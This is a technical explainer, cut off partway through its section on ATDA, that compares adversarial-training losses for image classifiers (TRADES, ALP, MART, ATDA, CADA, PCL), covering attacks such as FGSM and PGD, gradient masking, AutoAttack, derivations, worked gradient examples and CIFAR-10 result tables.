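# Feature-alignment adversarial training: what TRADES, ATDA, CADA and PCL penalise, and how their losses compare

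## What is feature-alignment adversarial training?

Feature-alignment adversarial training is a family of methods for making image classifiers harder to fool. An image classifier is a neural network that turns the pixel values of a picture into a class, such as "ship" or "frog". An attacker can usually make an ordinary classifier return the wrong class by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training counters this by attacking the training images and teaching the network to classify the attacked versions correctly. Feature-alignment methods add a penalty on the network's internal or output representations, so that the network represents an attacked image much like a clean one, or at least much like other images of its class.

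Four of these methods appeared within about two years. The oldest is ATDA, short for Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation, which Song, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation* (2018). TRADES, which stands loosely for TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization, comes from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019). PCL, the Prototype Conformity Loss, comes from *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019). CADA, Class-Aware Domain Adaptation, comes from *Class-Aware Domain Adaptation for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2020). The full names are better search terms for PCL and CADA, because other researchers use PCL for prototypical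 contrastive learning and CADA for contrastive adversarial domain adaptation, neither of which is a defence against attacks.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly in order to make a classifier get it wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual formal definition. Let $g_k(x)$ be the score a classifier gives to class $k$, and let $x$ be an image that it correctly assigns to class $c$. Then $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

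$$\arg\max_k g_k(x') \neq c, \qquad d(x, x') \le \epsilon, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^d.$$

The last condition requires $x'$ to be a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. In most of this literature, $d$ is the $\ell_\infty$ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. An attacker may therefore change every pixel, as long as no value changes by more than $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, which many papers round to 0.031. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it is typically 0.3.

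The budget has to be small enough that the attacker can't erase the content of the picture. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so no classifier could reach that accuracy against a strong attack, and the one used must have been too weak.

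*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation for why such small changes work, starting with a single linear unit that has $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$. If the attacker shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output grows by $\epsilon m n$. The effect increases with the number of inputs even though each input moves by only $\epsilon$, and images have thousands of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way. They changed how GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, classified an image with $\epsilon = 0.007$, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image.

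### FGSM and PGD

The same argument gave them a cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM. Write $L(\theta, x, y)$ for the classification loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on image $x$ with true label $y$. This is normally the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to $y$. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and takes one step of full size along its sign:

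$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

One backward pass through the network is enough. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and PGD-20 takes twenty steps. The extra steps make the attack much stronger. Hou and colleagues trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that correctly classified 92.66% of clean test images, but only 25.65% under FGSM at 0.031 and 7.31% under PGD-20.

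The strength of a PGD attack depends on its settings, so robust accuracies "under PGD" from different papers may come from quite different tests. In their CIFAR-10 tests, Zhang and colleagues used 20 steps of 0.003 against a budget of 0.031, so the attack could travel nearly twice the budget and had room to change direction. Mustafa and colleagues used 10 steps of one tenth of the budget each, just enough to get from the original image to the edge of the budget. Song and colleagues left out the random start.

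### Standard adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as a min-max problem, and most later work begins from it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that most increases the loss. The outer minimisation trains the network as usual, but on the attacked images. In practice, the trainer runs a few steps of PGD on each image in a batch, updates the weights on the results, and repeats with fresh attacks against the updated network. If the inner maximum were small for every image, no allowed perturbation would fool the network. PGD only approximates that maximum, so a low loss under PGD doesn't guarantee this, but Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that the approximation is decent.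 They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better.

On CIFAR-10 they trained a network against 7-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. Its clean accuracy (the share of unmodified test images classified correctly) was 87.3%, and its robust accuracy (the share still correct under a stated attack) was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD-20. The same architecture had reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training, so the defence gained robustness but lost about eight points of clean accuracy. This is the robustness-accuracy trade-off, and improving it is the main benefit claimed for nearly every alignment loss.

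The other complaint is that PGD training is slow. Each PGD step needs its own pass through the network, which multiplies training time by roughly the number of steps. FGSM is much faster, and Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM losses; on MNIST their network's error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at larger perturbation budgets, a network trained only on FGSM images overfits to them and shows no robustness to PGD. ATDA began as an attempt to get more general robustness from FGSM training.

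### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

A reported robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a better attack may succeed where the reported one failed. The bound is most often misleading because of gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines this as the case where the local gradient does not usefully line up with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. For example, when a network's output probabilities have saturated near 0 and 1, the loss and its gradient are numerically zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow even though adversarial examples still exist.

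*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. It found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning gradients that were missing or wrong, randomised, or vanishing or exploding. Attacks designed to get around these obstacles broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. PGD-based adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

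Their paper also lists warning signs that anyone can check in a table of results:

- FGSM does more damage than an iterative attack such as PGD.
- An attacker without access to the network's weights (a black-box attack) does better than one with full access (a white-box attack).
- Random search within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not help the attacker, or an unlimited budget still leaves some images correctly classified.

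Passing these checks does not clear a defence, as Athalye and colleagues concede that the list may not catch every case.

Croce and Hein wanted a test that did not depend on how carefully a defence's inventors had tuned the attack. They traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient approaches zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. A designer can cause this, deliberately or not, by multiplying all the class scores by a large constant. The scaling stalls PGD without changing the network's decisions or making it more robust. When Croce and Hein divided the scores of one published CIFAR-10 model by a constant, the same attack worked much better.

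Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy with an automatic step size. It begins with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and then resumes from the best point so far.
- **Targeted APGD-DLR** uses the same scheme on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, which rescaling the scores does not affect. It tries to push each image into nine wrong classes in turn.
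- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, instead of the largest loss within the budget.
- **Square Attack** is a black-box random search with up to 5,000 queries per image. It uses no gradients, so masking them is no protection.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein proposed this as a minimum test for new defences, and almost every model they tested had lower robust accuracy than previously reported.

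### Where a penalty can act

A loss that penalises "representations" could act at several points in the network. The feature extractor, a long stack of layers, turns the image $x$ into a vector $h(x)$, the penultimate features. A final linear layer turns the features into one score per class, the logits:

$$z(x) = W h(x) + b.$$

The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}.$$

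For CIFAR-10, the logits and the probabilities have ten entries each, while the features commonly have several hundred. Hou and colleagues write $\phi$ for the penultimate features, while Song and colleagues write $\varphi$ for the logits, so two formulas that look alike can constrain different layers.

Write $r(x)$ for whichever representation a method penalises, and $x'$ for the attacked copy of $x$. A common template for the pairwise losses, close to one that Waseda, Chang and Echizen set out in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024), is

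$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{a\,L(x', y) + b\,L(x, y)}_{\text{classification}} \; + \; \lambda \cdot \underbrace{\mathrm{Dist}\big(r(x), r(x')\big)}_{\text{alignment}}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0$ and $b = 0$, the template reduces to standard adversarial training. Methods that do not compare individual pairs replace the distance with another penalty $R$ on the representations of the whole batch.

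Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) is the simplest form of the template. It uses the logits as the representation and the squared Euclidean distance as the penalty. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) writes this penalty as $\|z(x) - z(x')\|_2^2$.

The classification loss varies between methods. TRADES applies it only to clean images, so attacked images affect training only through the penalty. ATDA applies it to both clean and attacked images. CADA sends clean images through the ordinary classifier but attacked images through a separate classification head, which it discards after training. The TRADES paper divides the penalty by $\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ means a weaker penalty.

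Song and colleagues and Hou and colleagues both argue for aligning representations because a perturbation that is invisible in the pixels grows from layer to layer, until clean and attacked images follow clearly different distributions near the output. Both groups treat this as a problem of domain adaptation, which means carrying a model over from one kind of data to another, and they try to close the gap. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, however, reports experiments in which ALP raised robustness but clean accuracy visibly fell, and it tentatively suggests that forcing the logits of two different distributions together is unreasonable. The two views are partly compatible, because a symmetric distance between clean and attacked representations shrinks whether the attacked one improves or the clean one gets worse.

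### Sorting the four losses

The losses differ in which layer the penalty acts on, what it compares, and whether it uses class labels. The penalty may compare an image with its attacked copy, the distribution of clean images with that of attacked images, or a sample with a point that represents its class.

| Method | Layer penalised | What the penalty compares | Labels used in the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
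| TRADES | Output probabilities | An image with its attacked copy | No |
| ATDA | Logits | Clean and attacked distributions (means and covariances); also each sample with class centres | Only for the class centres |
| CADA | Penultimate features | Clean and attacked distributions, through a domain discriminator | Only in the extra head, for attacked images |
| PCL | Several hidden layers, including the penultimate one | Each sample with learned class prototypes | Yes |

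The domain discriminator in CADA is a small network that learns to distinguish clean features from attacked ones, while the feature extractor learns to make them hard to distinguish. PCL learns one point in feature space for each class, called a prototype.

ATDA and CADA both use labels because, as both papers state, matching the distributions of clean and attacked images does not guarantee that images of one class land near each other. The distributions can match perfectly even when the attacked frogs sit where the clean ships are. TRADES avoids this problem by tying each image to its own attacked copy. Zhang and colleagues point out that it can also use unlabelled images, since its penalty needs no label.

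The name "feature alignment" does not fit this group well, because TRADES and ATDA penalise the network's outputs rather than its hidden features. The TRADES penalty compares softmax outputs, though Waseda and colleagues class TRADES as a logit-based method, in contrast to their own representation-based one. Every penalty in ATDA, including the one with class centres, acts on the logits. Both losses still change the hidden features, because their gradients flow back through the whole network.

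PCL acts on hidden features by pulling each sample towards the prototype of its class and pushing it away from the others. Attacked images are used only as additional training data. A clean image and its attacked copy end up close together if both settle near the same prototype, but no term in the loss measures the distance between them. Mustafa and colleagues even trained a version on clean images alone, whereas TRADES, ATDA and CADA need both clean and attacked images to compare. That leaves CADA as the only one of the four that literally aligns the hidden features of clean and attacked images.

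## What does TRADES penalise, and where does its loss come from?

TRADES penalises the change in a network's output probabilities when an attacker alters the image. In its usual form, the loss for an image $x$ with true label $y$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TRADES}} = \underbrace{-\log p_y(x)}_{\text{clean cross-entropy}} + \;\beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \underbrace{\sum_k p_k(x)\log\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x')}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p(x'))}.$$

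The sum on the right is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the clean and attacked images get the same probabilities, and positive otherwise. The weight $\beta$ sets how much this agreement counts relative to accuracy on clean images. Zhang and colleagues write it as $1/\lambda$. They derived the loss by splitting the error of a two-class classifier under attack into two parts and bounding each part. They then extended the result to many classes without proof.

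### Splitting the robust error

Suppose there are only two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, and the network outputs a single score $f(x)$ whose sign is its prediction. The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of clean images that the network gets wrong. The robust error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}$ is the share of images that it gets wrong somewhere within the perturbation budget, including those it gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of its decision boundary, so that an attacker can push them across. It follows that

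$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}.$$

This split holds by definition for every classifier, and it is useful because lowering one part can raise the other. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example in which the data are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between strips of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every point is close enough to a boundary for an attack to change the prediction. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time, but its robust error is also only 50% because no attack can change its prediction.

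The example is artificial because a shift of $\epsilon$ changes the true label. On photographs, $\epsilon$ is supposed to be too small to do that, so the example proves that a trade-off can exist but not that CIFAR-10 has one.

### From counted errors to a trainable loss

The number of errors has no useful gradient for training a network, so training uses a smoother surrogate loss $\phi$ instead, such as the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-a)$, where $a = f(x)y$ is positive when the prediction is right.

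Zhang and colleagues bound the natural error using an existing result about classification-calibrated losses. A loss is calibrated if, wherever one label is more likely than the other, any score with the wrong sign has a strictly higher expected loss than the best score. For such a loss, the natural error exceeds its lowest possible value $\mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}}$ by at most $\psi^{-1}(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi)$, where $\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)$ is the average surrogate loss, $\mathcal{R}^*_\phi$ is its minimum, and $\psi$ is a function that depends on $\phi$. For the hinge loss, $\psi(\theta) = \theta$, so the excess error is at most the excess loss.

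The boundary error takes a short chain of steps:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}} \;\le\; \Pr[X \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of the boundary}] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\max_{X'} \mathbf{1}\{f(X')f(X) < 0\} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\max_{X'} \phi\big(f(X')f(X)/\lambda\big).$$

The first inequality drops the requirement that the network classify the image correctly, which removes the label from the penalty. As a result, a misclassified image near the boundary counts twice, once in each half of the bound. The equality holds because an image is near the boundary when some allowed $X'$ gets a score of the opposite sign, which makes the product of the two scores negative. The final inequality holds because $\phi$ is at least 1 for negative inputs, and dividing by a positive $\lambda$ does not change the product's sign.

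Adding the two bounds gives

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{X'} \phi\big(f(X')f(X)/\lambda\big).$$

For training, Zhang and colleagues drop $\psi^{-1}$ and rely on $\lambda$ to compensate. They then minimise $\phi(f(X)Y)$ plus the worst-case $\phi(f(X)f(X')/\lambda)$. Standard adversarial training minimises the worst-case $\phi(f(X')Y)$, which also bounds the robust error but has no parameter for weighting accuracy on clean inputs against robustness.

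### What the tightness theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight in the worst case. For any excess robust error $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and any small margin $\xi$, there is a data distribution, a classifier and a $\lambda$ for which the excess robust error is exactly $\theta$ and the surrogate loss is within $\xi$ of the lowest value the bound allows. So no one can improve the bound for all distributions and classifiers at once. The theorem doesn't show how close the bound is for a particular network on particular images.

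The proof of the theorem uses an unusual case with two data points, where the best classifier would answer "positive" at both. The classifier in the proof answers "negative" everywhere, so it has no decision boundary and all of its robust error is natural error. A very small $\lambda$ makes the robustness term almost vanish. The proof therefore does not test the robustness term, which is the part of the bound that makes TRADES different from ordinary training.

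Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between the two sides of the bound on a real task, telling handwritten 1s from 3s with a perturbation budget of 0.1. The gap was 0.006 to 0.007, which they call very small. But the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the true value.

Even a close bound would not ensure that minimising it produces the most robust classifier. In *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*, Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023) constructed two-class problems where it does not, allowing only linear classifiers with weight vectors of length 1. In one problem, one of these classifiers has zero robust error, but minimising the TRADES loss gives a quite different one for every value of $\lambda$. They also point out that the original bound assumes the classifier can be any measurable function, whereas in practice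 it must be one that the chosen architecture can express.

Standard adversarial training uses a cross-entropy loss that lacks the same guarantee, so the missing guarantee is no reason to go back to it. Awasthi and colleagues, and later *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), propose replacement losses that have such guarantees under stated conditions.

### The multi-class loss in numbers

For more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues replaced $\phi$ with the cross-entropy between probability vectors and moved $\lambda$ outside the loss. They call the extension a heuristic, and neither theorem covers it.

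The penalty in the TRADES paper is the cross-entropy $-\sum_k p_k(x)\log p_k(x')$, which equals $\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p(x'))$ plus the entropy of the clean prediction. The attacker can't change the clean prediction, so the same $x'$ maximises both the cross-entropy and the KL divergence. The weight updates differ a little, because the cross-entropy also rewards confident clean predictions. Later papers usually write KL, but not always in the same direction. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses $\mathrm{KL}(p(x')\,\|\,p(x))$. Zhang and colleagues allow either order.

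*Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* (2022) compares the TRADES loss with standard adversarial training by writing cross-entropy as a KL divergence. The two are equal when the label is a vector $\mathbf{y}$ with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Standard adversarial training therefore minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\mathbf{y}\,\|\,p(x'))$, which compares the prediction on the attacked input $x'$ directly with the label. TRADES compares the clean prediction with the label and the attacked prediction with the clean one.

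Take three classes, of which the first is correct. Suppose the network gives the clean image probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the attacked image (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), so the attack has changed the answer to class 2. The penalty is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} = 0.392 - 0.183 + 0 \approx 0.21 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The clean cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.7 \approx 0.36$. At $\beta = 6$ the penalty contributes 1.25, more than three quarters of the total loss of 1.61. At $\beta = 1$ the total is only 0.57, which is less than the 0.92 ($-\ln 0.4$) that standard adversarial training would charge for the same attacked image. With the two predictions swapped, the KL divergence would be 0.23.

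### What the KL term does to the gradient

The penalty sends gradients back through both the attacked image's output and the clean image's output, a split that *$\ell_\infty$-Robustness and Beyond* (2021) writes out explicitly. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, derived the gradient for each set of logits. With $p = p(x)$ and $q = p(x')$, their results simplify to

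$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_j(x')} = q_j - p_j, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_j(x)} = p_j\Big(\log\frac{p_j}{q_j} - \mathrm{KL}\Big).$$

The gradient with respect to the attacked image's scores is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient, with the clean prediction in place of the label. In the example it equals (−0.3, 0.3, 0). Training moves against the gradient, so the attacked image's score for the true class rises and its score for class 2 falls. The gradient reaches zero once the attacked image's prediction matches the clean one. Standard adversarial training would give a larger gradient, (−0.6, 0.5, 0.1), which approaches zero only as the network gives the true class a probability close to 1.

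On the clean side, the penalty's gradient is about (0.25, −0.22, −0.02), which lowers the clean image's score for the true class. The clean cross-entropy's gradient is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), which raises it. At $\beta = 1$ the cross-entropy is slightly stronger. At $\beta = 6$ the penalty is nearly five times as strong as the cross-entropy on that score, and the update makes the two predictions agree partly by making the clean one worse. In this example, the two effects on the score cancel at a $\beta$ of about 1.2.

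The effect is much weaker when the clean prediction is confident, so it is largest for clean images the network is already unsure about. If the clean probabilities were (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and the attacked ones stayed the same, the penalty's gradient on the true class would be 0.08 on the clean side and 0.58, in absolute value, on the attacked side. These figures treat each logit as independent, but a real network uses the same weights for both images.

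The balance between the two loss terms also changes during training. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that the clean cross-entropy dominates the TRADES gradient in the first epochs. This would be expected if a network that has learned little produces similar outputs for a clean image and its adversarial version.

### The attack used in training

Unlike the attack in standard adversarial training, the one in TRADES maximises the KL term and never uses the label. As *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) puts the difference, it generates the image whose predicted distribution differs most from the clean one, instead of the most adversarial image. For each batch, the trainer does the following:

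1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.001 to each image to get a starting point $x'$.
2. Run $K$ steps of PGD from there, following the gradient of the penalty.
3. Update the weights once on the clean cross-entropy plus $\beta$ times the penalty at the final $x'$.

The noise is necessary because the penalty is at its minimum when $x' = x$, so the gradient there is zero and an attack that started at $x$ would stay there. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used ten steps of size 0.007 with a perturbation budget of 0.031.

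If the network classifies the clean image correctly, moving the prediction as far as possible usually means moving it away from the true class, so the two kinds of attack have similar effects. If the clean prediction is wrong, they can conflict. Suppose the first class is again correct, but the clean probabilities are (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). An altered image with probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) has the same KL of 0.21 as before, even though the alteration corrected the mistake. The KL attack may well produce this image, and the penalty then trains the network to move its prediction back towards the wrong class. An attack on the classification loss would not move the prediction towards the true class.

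### The sweep over β

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 at each of ten values of $\beta$. They tested each network with PGD-20 with a perturbation budget of 0.031.

| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
| 0.6 | 87.50 | 43.37 |
| 0.8 | 87.11 | 44.17 |
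| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

PGD-20 is a weak test by current standards, so these numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but they still show how the trade-off changes with $\beta$. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only 6 more points of robust accuracy and reduced clean accuracy by another 5. The last step, from 4 to 5, added 0.4 points of robust accuracy, about as much as the spread the paper reports for a single setting (0.33), and reduced clean accuracy by more than a point. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the whole sweep, probably because the task is easier.

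The main TRADES results use a much larger network, WRN-34-10. With $\beta = 1$ it reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, and with $\beta = 6$ it reached 84.92% and 56.61%. Under the same attack, the network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.30% and 47.04%, so TRADES at $\beta = 1$ was ahead on both. Running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 20 lowered the robust accuracy of the TRADES networks by less than a quarter of a percentage point. But more steps of the same attack are a limited check, and *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines cases where TRADES-trained networks look more robust than they are.

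TRADES won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, a contest with about 2,000 submissions in which attackers saw only the predicted labels. Attackers needed an average perturbation 11.41% larger to fool the winning entry than to fool the runner-up.

### Adversarial logit pairing

The idea of tying an attacked image to its clean original is older than TRADES. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, argued that adversarial training leaves out something useful. It teaches the network that an altered photograph of a cat is still a cat, but nothing in the loss tells it that the altered photograph resembles that particular original more than any other cat. Their full loss adds the squared logit distance to the cross-entropy on both images:

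$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ALP}} = -\log p_y(x') - \log p_y(x) + \beta\,\|z(x) - z(x')\|_2^2.$$

ALP generates the attacked image with ordinary PGD on the classification loss. Unlike TRADES, it also trains the network to classify that image correctly, so the label still guides the prediction on the attacked image when the prediction on the clean image is poor.

The gradient of the ALP penalty is $2\beta(z(x') - z(x))$ with respect to the attacked logits and the negative of that with respect to the clean ones. The penalty therefore pulls the clean logits towards the attacked logits as strongly as it pulls the attacked logits towards the clean ones, however confident the clean prediction is. The KL penalty pulls the clean logits less strongly when the clean prediction is confident.

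Unlike the KL divergence, ALP's squared distance also penalises logit changes that leave the probabilities the same. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so it doesn't change the KL divergence either. In the worked example, if the logits are the logarithms of the probabilities, the squared distance is 1.15. Adding 5 to every attacked logit raises it to about 80, while the probabilities and the KL divergence stay the same.

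Kannan and colleagues thought this might help. They compared ALP on MNIST with virtual adversarial training, an earlier method for learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. That method finds the perturbation that maximises the KL divergence between clean and attacked predictions, then trains the network to reduce that divergence. ALP did consistently better, even when they reversed the direction of the KL. They suggested that the KL's gradients may saturate, or that keeping the logits centred on the same value may make learning easier. Virtual adversarial training used the same kind of attack and penalty before TRADES did. Zhang and colleagues cite it but object that it lacks theoretical guarantees. They added the derivation from robust error and evidence that such a loss works as a defence on CIFAR-10.

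Cui and colleagues proved that the KL divergence has the same gradients as the sum of two simpler losses. One is a cross-entropy that pulls the attacked prediction towards the clean one. The other is a squared error on the differences between pairs of logits, which acts only on the clean image and weights each pair of classes by the product of their clean probabilities. TRADES is therefore closer to ALP, because it already performs a kind of logit pairing on the clean side, though this pairing ignores constant shifts in the logits and weakens as the clean prediction becomes confident.

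A network can also reduce the ALP penalty by shrinking all its logits, without learning anything about attacks. In a similar test on MNIST, Kannan and colleagues penalised large logits and added random noise to the training images, without adversarial training. This reached 86.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 93.2% for training on a mixture of clean and attacked images. Some of ALP's measured benefit may therefore come from smaller logits rather than from the pairing. Their main result was on ImageNet, where ALP raised accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 27.9%, but a stronger attack soon eliminated that gain.

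### MART

TRADES applies the same weight $\beta$ to every image. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, asked whether images that the network gets wrong should count differently. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training, then selected the 13% of training images that it misclassified and an equal number that it classified correctly. Robust accuracy fell sharply when they retrained without attacking the misclassified images, but changed little when they left the correctly classified group unattacked instead. Adding a KL penalty helped for both groups, but more for the misclassified images.

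Their method, MART (Misclassification Aware adveRsarial Training), turns this into a weight on the KL term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MART}} = \underbrace{-\log p_y(x') - \log\Big(1 - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(x')\Big)}_{\text{boosted cross-entropy}} + \;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big).$$

The factor $1 - p_y(x)$ is close to 1 when the network gives the true class a low probability on the clean image, and close to 0 when that probability is high. In the worked example it is 0.3, so at $\beta = 6$ the weighted penalty falls from 1.25 to 0.38. The boosted cross-entropy adds a term that penalises the probability of the most likely wrong class on the attacked image. The loss has no cross-entropy on the clean image. As in ALP, the attack maximises the classification loss, and Wang and colleagues saw no benefit from maximising the KL divergence instead.

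The table shows how these changes affect the gradient when each loss is applied to the same pair of predictions. It gives the push on the true class's logit (the gradient with its sign reversed), so a positive number means that training raises the logit.

| Loss | Push on the attacked image | Push on the clean image |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | +0.60 | 0 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | +1.80 | −1.17 |
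| ALP, β = 1 | +1.72 | −0.82 |
| MART, β = 6 | +1.54 | −0.18 |

The sizes depend on the chosen weights, so the balance between the two columns is more informative than any single entry. MART pushes the attacked prediction up about as hard as TRADES does but hardly pushes the clean one down. This is because the weight scales the penalty down. The weight also shrinks as $p_y(x)$, the clean probability of the true class, grows, so minimising the penalty also directly pushes that probability up.

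Wang and colleagues report 83.07% clean and 55.57% PGD-20 accuracy for MART in their main CIFAR-10 comparison, against 82.90% and 50.25% for TRADES. The TRADES figures exactly match those Zhang and colleagues report for $\beta = 4$, so the two methods may not have been trained with the same recipe. On WRN-34-10, clean accuracy was nearly equal and the PGD-20 gap was smaller, with 58.56% for MART and 56.40% for TRADES at each method's best checkpoint. By the last epoch, TRADES had fallen to 53.16% and MART to 57.39%.

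The weighting explains only part of MART's lead, since robust accuracy dropped both when Wang and colleagues removed the weight and when they replaced the boosted cross-entropy with the ordinary one. Other researchers disagree about which images need the penalty most. Yang, Kong and Kim, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, give extra weight to images that are vulnerable to attack, whether or not the network classifies the clean version correctly. *The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend* (2023) takes nearly the opposite view to MART, arguing that aligning misclassified images is unnecessary or even harmful because a wrong clean prediction is a poor target for the prediction on the attacked image.

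## How does ATDA match the statistics of clean and adversarial images?

ATDA penalises differences between the logit statistics of a whole batch of clean images and those of their attacked copies, whereas TRADES, ALP and MART compare each image with its own attacked copy. Song and colleagues hoped the penalties would make a network trained on FGSM images resist stronger attacks too, and in their own tests they did. Three other groups later retrained ATDA, and in most of their tests the penalties helped little or not at all.

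### Why train on one-step attacks?

ATDA is appealing because it trains quickly. In *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020) report that ATDA took about 9 hours to train on CIFAR-10, while training on a seven-step attack took about 31 hours on the same graphics card.

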